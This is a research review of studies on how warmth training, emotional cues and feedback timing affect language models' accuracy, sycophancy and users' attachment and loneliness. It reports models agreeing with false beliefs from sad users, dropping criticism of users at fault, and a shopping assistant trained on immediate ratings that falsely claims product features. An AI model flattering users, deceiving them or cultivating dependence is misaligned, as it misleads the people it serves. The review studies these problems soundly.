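In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on friendlier versions of ordinary replies. They started with conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection, filtered out unsafe material, and took equal numbers of each type of conversation, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

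GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and factual accuracy exactly the same. The warmer replies used expressions of empathy, validating language, informal wording and words like "we". The researchers then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers used GPT-2 to estimate how much more likely a reply was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions from the end of the second pass. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

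The models answered 500 questions on each of trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

The original models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 35 per cent of questions, depending on the task. The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages, so the range presumably covers the worst-affected models or conditions.

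Ibrahim and colleagues then added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or the stakes. In some tests, the user also suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| – admiration or deference in particular | 5.2 |
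| An emotion | 8.9 |
| – sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The difference in accuracy between warm and original models grew much larger when users expressed sadness, but did not change significantly when they expressed anger or happiness. In the paper's example, a user is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

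Warm models made 11 points more errors when the user expressed a wrong belief, but they also made about 7 points more when the user expressed no belief. Most of the 11-point increase therefore reflects a general loss of accuracy, and only about 4 points reflect extra sycophancy.

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples are about, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of conditions. The researchers' 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made this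 comparison only for Qwen and the larger Llama, and the 2026 paper added GPT-4o.

The warm models matched the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The effect was therefore not simply a loss of general ability, and a developer who relied on these tests would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The warm models' replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

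Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so training can make a model warmer without making it less likely to refuse them. This may be because Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals among the training examples, so the models learned to refuse warmly, whereas Meta's heart model gave refusals low scores. But the test used plainly harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether a warm model would still decline to be someone's girlfriend.

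Operators can also reduce a model's accuracy without training it, by asking for warmth in the system prompt, though this effect was weaker and less consistent than that of training. When users stated a wrong belief, performance fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B.

It's less clear which part of the warm style lowered accuracy. The style included validating language, so the models may have learned to validate people as well as to be kind to them. Some rewrites may also have changed the content. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o had softened or dropped a correction in 3 per cent of the replies, or about 110 of them, a random sample of 50 would have had a 22 per cent chance of missing them all.

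Some evidence also suggests that empathy need not make a model more agreeable. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users. When none of those users wanted validation, the trained model excused people who were at fault barely more often than before. The drawback that Ibrahim and colleagues found may therefore depend on the examples or rewards a developer uses. They suggest training on warm, honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's, but did not try it.

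### Users who are sad or lonely

Chat models without extra training for warmth also become less critical when the conversation shows that the user is upset. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first commented on each post as if it were about a stranger, then replied to it as if the user had written it.

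In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk in college. The juror kept quiet about this and pushed the jury towards a conviction. When the story was about a stranger, the model wrote that this was highly unethical. When the user was the juror and had been feeling sad lately, the model wrote that some satisfaction with the outcome was understandable.

Claude stopped criticising 27.7 per cent of the posters it had criticised when they were treated as strangers once it answered them directly. The figure was 46.3 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, and the other models fell in between. The models rarely changed in the opposite direction. Llama dropped its criticism of about 81 posters and added criticism of one.

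Some of this difference may be harmless. The researchers asked the models to comment on the stranger's behaviour but not on the user's. A reply that passed no judgement counted as not finding fault, so a model could score as sycophantic just because it hadn't been asked to judge.

The effect of emotion is harder to attribute to other causes, because those tests changed only the system prompt's description of how the user had been feeling. Loneliness raised the rate of dropped criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. The increase for joy suggests that much of the effect comes from mentioning any emotion.

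Gemini's rate rose by 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion, while Claude's and Llama's changed least. But Claude was more sensitive when users described their feelings in the conversation itself, where distress raised its rate by 16 points. A test that only puts the user's mood in the system prompt would therefore underestimate how much Claude softens its replies to someone who confides in it.

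Li and colleagues also tested the models on 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. The models rarely switched from disagreement to full agreement. When users were in a bad mood, the models tended to avoid taking a position, for instance by shifting to a broader, less contentious topic. The researchers call this evasive sycophancy.

The largest effects were for GPT-4o. Telling it that the user was distressed raised the share of its disagreements that turned into neutral replies by 57.9 percentage points. That figure is not very reliable, because GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 of the posts. But several models showed the same shift from disagreement to neutrality, which a sycophancy test that counts only agreement would miss.

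This study varied the user's mood but not the model's warmth. Its results fit with what Ibrahim and colleagues found about sadness, but they can't show that a warm manner makes models hold back criticism.

### Steering a model towards friendship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined how a warmer model affects people. About 2,000 people talked for four weeks to versions of Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user.

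The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues wrote thousands of test cases with the help of other language models, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They then trained a single list of numbers, v, that made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it to the activations at one middle layer, and less likely when they subtracted it:

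steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × v

At λ = 1 the model is at its most relationship-seeking, at λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual. The trial also used λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5.

Besides being warm, a relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had personal experiences, gradually tells the user about itself and shows that it cares about the relationship. Some of this is close to reciprocation, although the model may do it before the user has shown any affection.

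Steering has a practical advantage over a system prompt, which users can override. In a simulated test, users told the model to act more like a tool or more like a close friend. Models that relied on prompts moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

A sample of British adults chosen to match the census talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five values of λ, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who completed at least one session, 91 per cent stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

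The table compares everyone who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above zero) with everyone who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below zero). Differences are in points on 100-point scales.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
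| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal matters | +2.5 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Over that time, people came to find the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging and the relationship-avoiding models more engaging.

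The trial supports the idea that people initially respond more to relational behaviour, but it also shows that a reward based on first impressions would overvalue that behaviour. Raters who compare replies in one sitting, or users who press a heart in their first week, will tend to overstate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking model a month later.

Most ratings peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because the model seemed overbearing. If real users react the same way, rewarding a model for being liked would make it moderately friendly but no more than that. Kirk and colleagues compared their steered versions with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. By that estimate, many developers could still have made their models more popular by making them somewhat friendlier.

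### Liking it less and missing it more

People found the relationship-seeking models less engaging over time but did not become less attached to them. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants also felt less connected and understood over time, and this decline was faster with the relationship-seeking models.

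Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

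"Dependency" is a strong word for this evidence. The classification measured wanting with a single weekly question about sadness that the conversations were over. Someone whose sadness rose slightly while their enjoyment fell slightly could be counted in the group, and some people who talked to cold models were counted too. The estimate of one in 23 also comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, so the true number could be quite different.

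The researchers also tried to observe attachment directly by letting participants choose, at the end, whether to say goodbye to the model, which took extra time, or just leave. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about parting than those who left. But people with relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

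The trial could not measure retention because it paid participants £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week, which gave them a reason to return whatever they thought of the model. Participants' statements that they might seek AI companionship in future are weaker evidence of engagement than opening an app without being paid.

It's also uncertain how much of the effect came from affection, because steering changed sycophancy as well. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. This supports Ibrahim and colleagues' finding with a different method, but it means participants may have liked the friendlier versions partly because those versions agreed with them more.

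### Mood and mental health after a month

Relationship-seeking models left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation than relationship-avoiding ones did, a difference of about 2.5 points out of 100. This benefit shrank over the month, and questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being showed no detectable difference between the two groups.

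The confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over four weeks was probably tiny. A tiny average effect doesn't rule out rare, serious harm. If a relationship-seeking model badly harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely contain no such case, even if everyone in it had used that model.

The topic of conversation made slightly more difference than the model's manner. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had debated politics. They did no worse than people who had only one session, though that comparison was not randomized. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations did little direct harm but displaced something more useful.

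### Does a chatbot make people less lonely?

Some experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an overview published by an app maker, reports that people felt less lonely after briefly chatting with a companion bot, and that a conversation with a human helped about as much. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, also note some evidence of short-term relief and better mood, alongside reports of dependence and self-harm. These findings are compatible with the steering trial, because a person can feel better for an evening and still be no less lonely a month later.

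In a longer experiment at the University of British Columbia, researchers split nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). One group texted with another student they didn't know, one chatted daily with a companion designed to be warm, attentive and validating, and one wrote a single sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Those who used the companion ended up about as lonely as those who kept the journal.

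Chatbot use can affect loneliness even when the chatbot is not acting as a friend. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

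Productivity was the most common use for 84 per cent of these participants. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. This could explain a link between heavy use and loneliness regardless of the model's tone, so the link alone is not evidence against warmth.

As *When the market asks no price* notes, people in the 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness. The trial randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as text or voice, but they chose how much to use it, so the result about daily use is a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used ChatGPT more.

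Moen describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and that lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Each may therefore contribute to the other. Measuring the same people repeatedly helps to establish which came first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both.

### Confiding in a companion

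The largest of these questions is about people who already use companions heavily. The main evidence is a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, which Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *千万别随便跟AI掏心窝子，斯坦福研究揭露了一个扎心真相* (2026), describes the results. Fewer than 12 per cent of users said that companionship was their main purpose, yet more than half called their chatbot something like a friend, companion or partner. Among the 244 people who shared their chat logs, more than 80 per cent of conversations involved seeking comfort or emotional support.

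People with few friends used the chatbots more and had lower well-being, particularly if they had come for companionship. But some heavy users who found their chats interesting and meaningful had high well-being. People who confided in the chatbot also tended to have lower well-being, whereas confiding in a friend usually brings people closer.

SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) treats this as evidence that confiding in a chatbot is bad for users. A survey can't establish that, because someone who is unhappy and has nobody else to talk to has more reason to confide in a chatbot, and would probably report low well-being even if the chatbot helped a little. Zhao also said that companions were built to keep users engaged, but the survey did not examine how Character.AI trained its models.

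### Attachment in the strict sense

Psychologists disagree about whether "attachment" is the right word. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not prove attachment or addiction.

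In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world and is upset by separation. Liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough to count as attachment. Addiction also requires more than heavy use, such as losing control of the habit or continuing despite real harm. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These results are good evidence of companionship, but they don't test most of the criteria for attachment or addiction.

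The review is not presented as exhaustive, and the records of the original search no longer exist. Failing to find proof of attachment also doesn't rule it out, especially when few studies have tested for it.

Kirk and colleagues' trial meets only some of the strict definition. Participants were sadder to part from relationship-seeking models and relied on them somewhat more, which relates to distress at separation and turning to the model for help. The trial did not test whether anyone used the model as a secure base or kept talking to it after it had begun to damage their life.

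## Training on later outcomes and on what users say next

The four-week steering trial suggested that users at first rate relationship-seeking replies too highly. Several research groups still take the reward from real or simulated users, but change when the user gives a judgement or what the developer learns from it. Most tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on practical tasks such as shopping and writing.

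### Judging advice after seeing the outcome

With hindsight feedback, a rater judges a conversation only after seeing what happened to the person who acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, with Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants. Each simulated customer had one firm requirement. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the customer could not.

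In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television that plays 3D films. Option A costs $1,807 and option B costs $1,475, and both play them. Option C costs $953, but the table doesn't show whether it plays them. The model trained on immediate feedback replied that all three play 3D films and that C was the cheapest. The model trained with hindsight replied that C's 3D capability was not specified and recommended B.

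Suppose C turns out not to play 3D films. The ratings below are invented, but the last column uses the researchers' measure of true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Reply | Purchase | Rating after the chat | Rating after trying a 3D film | True utility |
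|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three play 3D films | C, $953 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| B is the cheapest that definitely does | B, $1,475 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A customer who can't check either reply will prefer the false one, which saves $522, so immediate feedback teaches the model to imitate it. Hindsight feedback teaches the model to imitate the true reply instead.

To collect the training data, Liang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B play a customer who visited two shops, decided what to buy and chose which shop gave the better service. In the hindsight version, the model was told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before it chose the better service. They trained the assistants on 10,000 of these comparisons per task, using reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation.

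After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, Llama 2 had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71, where buying nothing would have scored 0. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, and utility was higher, at 0.18. The pattern was the same for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

They then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people, who each took part in one shopping scenario and saw replies the model had generated in advance.

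| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Participants initially rated their satisfaction with the two versions about equally, so an A/B test based on those ratings would have missed the difference. But they were not spending their own money, and they learned the outcome within minutes.

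A misleading reply can still be rewarded in hindsight if the customer never discovers the problem. In another example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A ($950) and option B ($770) both had them, but the hindsight-trained Llama 2 said that only A did. The customer bought A, which met the requirement, and never learned that B would have met it for $180 less. A rater who knew every product's features would have caught the false claim, but real customers rarely have that information.

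### Scoring the rest of the conversation

Another method scores a reply by how the conversation goes afterwards. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play the user and continue the conversation for a few exchanges after each candidate reply. They averaged the following score over the simulated continuations:

conversation reward = task success − length penalty + interactivity

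The length penalty rises with how much text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates interactivity, a simulated engagement signal, from 0 to 1. Chai's continuation labels favoured replies that kept the conversation going, but this reward penalises extra messages unless they improve the result.

The method can reward clarifying questions, which Meta's thumbs-up model undervalued. In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. The original Llama 3.1 8B wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained version first asked what the user wanted, and eventually produced code that passed every test. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the original's fuller answer higher, but the conversation-level reward was higher for the question.

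Wu and colleagues compared their most interactive version with the original Llama prompted to ask questions. Their version solved 13 per cent of coding problems, up from 11, and 16.5 per cent of maths problems, up from 12.5. Its interactivity score on document editing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100. An AI judge gave that score in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what such judges score highly. But looking ahead did help, because the same combination of rewards worked less well when the researchers applied it only to the immediate reply.

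In a study with 201 crowdworkers, people who wrote a document with the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original Llama. One user of the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28 per cent of clear questions, compared with 10 per cent for the original model, and on 53 per cent of ambiguous ones, compared with 16 per cent.

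*UserRL* (2025) also supports scoring whole conversations. In its experiments with simulated users, this worked better than giving each turn its own reward.

### Learning from what users write back

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Of the messages after the opening one, 55 per cent were new requests and 36 per cent tried the same request again with a correction, clarification or other feedback. Another 7 per cent repeated the request, and only 2 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. A training signal based on whether the user continues the conversation would count all of these messages as successes, although about 43 per cent came from people still trying to get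 what they had asked for.

A slow reply can also make people less likely to continue. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. The wait had no detectable effect on which answer users voted for.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the user messages that contained feedback. If a user asked for more statistics, for example, the model rewrote its earlier reply to include them. Direct preference optimisation on the original and rewritten replies could then teach the model to include such details the first time. A summary of each user's past conversations helped the model learn what different users wanted.

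OpenAI's o3 judged the resulting model's replies against ChatGPT's originals. The untrained Llama won 32.5 per cent of comparisons and the trained model won 52 per cent. A third version, trained on rewrites made without seeing the user's feedback, won 46.3 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the improvement didn't require the feedback. Ten people compared 50 replies each and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6 per cent of the time, but this test did not measure how much of that preference was due to the feedback.

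The follow-up messages came from real users who were replying to ChatGPT. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so some corrections may concern mistakes that Llama had not made. The results also depended heavily on using a reward model to filter out poor rewrites. Without this filter, the improvement over the untrained model was only 2.5 points. A reward model that favours agreement could therefore bring back some of the sycophancy that learning from corrections might otherwise reduce.

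Refusals are a harder problem. If the model declines a harmful request and the user replies "just answer the question", the method could treat a rewrite that complies as an improvement. Jin and colleagues recognise that follow-ups can include harmful feedback and attempts to get around safety rules, but they don't report how training changed refusals. Unlike a missing heart reaction, written feedback at least lets a developer distinguish "you misunderstood me" from "stop refusing".

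Such training also does not necessarily make a general assistant warmer. The researchers examined the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 84.5 per cent favoured a serious, formal tone and 4.9 per cent a casual, friendly and humorous one. Users of companion apps would probably give very different feedback.

### Rewarding autonomy, second thoughts and well-being

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to leave important choices to the programmer. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code was in programs people had written. They then trained the assistant to complete only the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold.

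Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The first two have a combined probability of 0.86, but adding the third lowers it to 0.26. The assistant therefore learns to write two tokens and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to the comparison model. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, although it made 38 per cent fewer. A developer who judged success by the number of suggestions would have favoured the comparison model.

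The rule doesn't transfer easily to personal conversations, because a predictable action can still be an important choice. Someone who has texted an ex every night this week will predictably do so again, but a good friend might encourage them to think first.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, measured how users' ratings of chatbot replies changed over time, but didn't train a model on those changes. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate a reply straight away, and again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on it. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Trust was the only one of the five reported measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and the evidence is weak because there were so few participants.

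Training on well-being itself is still mostly a proposal. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

They describe a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" may be reasonable once, but repeated over several weeks it could keep the user from facing the truth. Developers could reward replies that invite the user to consider another perspective, or compare whole conversations by how much regret users later report.

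Anderson and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. If the predicted chance of a good outcome rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after a reply, the reply could receive a reward of 0.06. This would provide feedback long before the outcome was known, but it would also reward replies that raised the prediction without making a good outcome more likely.

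Similarly, *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests turning repeated measurements of users into rewards or limits for training, and *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) proposes considering users' cognitive capacity, relationships, and agency and identity as well as their feelings.

### Effects on warmth, sycophancy and refusal

The only refusal result for these methods comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested Llama 3 on requests for private email addresses after training it only on shopping conversations. The original model refused 62 per cent of the time, the version trained on immediate feedback 58 per cent, and the version trained with hindsight 71 per cent. Perhaps learning to point out when a product feature was unspecified also made the model more likely to respond that it didn't have an address. The test doesn't show how the model would respond to other harmful requests or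 to a request to be someone's partner.

On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the hindsight version scored 0.667, slightly better than the original model (0.685) and the version trained on immediate feedback (0.700).

The clearest evidence on warmth comes from ordinary ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbots' replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people rated the trained models 4 to 6 points out of 100 higher than the original, without knowing which was which. On ten-point scales, an AI judge scored the trained models 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking and 0.50 points higher on sycophancy than models without this training.

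People had given the original ratings right after reading each reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether delayed judgements would have prevented these changes. It does show that participants' behaviour often didn't match their preferences. They wrote first, or most, to the model they preferred in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

Wu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Ellis and colleagues tested task quality and user preference, but not affection or refusal. *RLVER* trained a model for empathy, but such training increased sycophancy when some simulated users wanted validation.

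### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 people in each of ten scenarios. It preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, but with so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 74 per cent. Comparing it with majority votes also leaves out disagreements between individuals.

However, the simulator may not need to be very accurate. When Llama 2 predicted the outcomes used to train it, true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do little harm if they don't depend on what the assistant writes. For example, the simulator doesn't need the sales conversation to predict whether a television plays 3D films.

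That safeguard wouldn't work for a companion chatbot. To predict whether a lonely user will call a friend or become more dependent on the chatbot, a simulator has to use the conversation itself. A reply could then earn a high reward by causing the simulator to mispredict its effects.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, talk to the models and rank them. It put the four models in the same overall order as the real participants did, but matched an individual's favourite only 32 per cent of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. Real participants were more likely to rank a model first when it was relationship-seeking, but simulated participants were not. Experiments with simulated users may therefore underestimate how strongly real feedback encourages relationship-seeking behaviour.

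### Can a chatbot manipulate later approval?

A later judgement is most useful when the user has learned something in the meantime. One participant in the browser study had confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues until one explained that the policy had been repealed. Someone whose chatbot professes love may never make a comparable discovery.

Users can also grow more attached over time, as the steering trial suggested. Return visits are a delayed signal, and according to OpenAI employees they favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Training on approval measured later could therefore reward dependence instead of good advice.

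The waiting period also has to match the time over which the effects appear. In Liang and colleagues' theory, each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the rater sees the first N + 1 steps, the share of the total weight still unseen is

unseen share = γ^(N + 1)

A shopper may learn nearly everything that matters within a few days, but a companion chatbot may affect someone's life for years. If each week counts 1 per cent less than the one before, a rater who sees only the first five weeks misses 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, of the total weight.

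### Measuring well-being without paternalism

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers to complete established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, days or weeks after a conversation. These could help a company choose between two versions of a chatbot, but they are too imprecise to score individual replies. Judging by the steering trial's results, any effect is unlikely to exceed 0.05 standard deviations, and reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 6,300 people in each group. People who were doing badly might also be less likely to answer, which could make a harmful version look safe.

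Linking conversations to later outcomes also raises privacy problems because it requires more information about people's lives. The browser study kept browsing records on the user's computer and asked permission before sharing records from each relevant period. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree.

To avoid paternalism, they propose that users choose the well-being mode, get a reason whenever it challenges them, and can overrule it or switch it off. They admit that labels and default settings can still steer people. And because the mode is optional, someone who mainly wants validation can avoid it.

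Letting users choose the mode doesn't settle what it should reward, either. Someone who talks to a companion every evening and sees few friends may report being satisfied with life. A reward based on life satisfaction would train the chatbot to continue as before, while one based on the user's relationships with other people would train it to push for a change the user may not want.

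## Training methods that target flattery or character directly

Developers who already know which habit they want to remove can target it directly, without using feedback from users to find it. Researchers have reduced sycophancy by changing the training examples, the reward or the model's internal activations. Others start from a written description of the character they want the model to have. Most of them tested the results on fixed questions, so there is much more evidence about how these methods affect agreement with users than about how they affect warmth or whether users come back.

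### Examples in which the user's opinion doesn't matter

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to judge whether a claim is true regardless of who believes it. They turned 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. In each example, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim and asked the model for its view, and the correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

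The researchers first showed each model the claims without the professor's opinion, and removed those it got wrong. If a model can't identify whether a claim is true, training can't teach it to put the truth above the professor's opinion, and may teach it to guess. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training.

They then tested the models on absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, all but the smallest model rejected almost all of these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected them either way. The smallest, with eight billion parameters, started accepting every false sum, perhaps because it had passed the filter by guessing. On questions with no right answer, such as political ones, all the models repeated the user's view less often, by 4.7 to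 10 per cent.

These models are old, and they answered by choosing A or B, so the experiment can't show whether their tone changed. Consistency training, a more recent method, also works on chat replies. The model first answers a plain question. The developer then adds an irrelevant cue to the question, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond as it did without the cue. The training targets are the model's own replies, so nobody has to write the right answers and the targets don't go out of date.

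Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of this method. One trains the model to write the same words with and without the cue, and the other trains it to have the same activations while it reads the question. For comparison, they also trained models on old answers from GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user had suggested, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the user suggested no answer.

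| Model | Training | Avoids the suggested answer | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| | Same words | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| | Same activations | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| | Old answers | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| | Same words | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| | Same activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| | Old answers | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Both versions helped Gemma without reducing its knowledge. Gemini was less sycophantic to begin with and gained at most three points. The old answers made Gemini worse on both measures, so reusing an outdated set of anti-sycophancy examples can harm a model.

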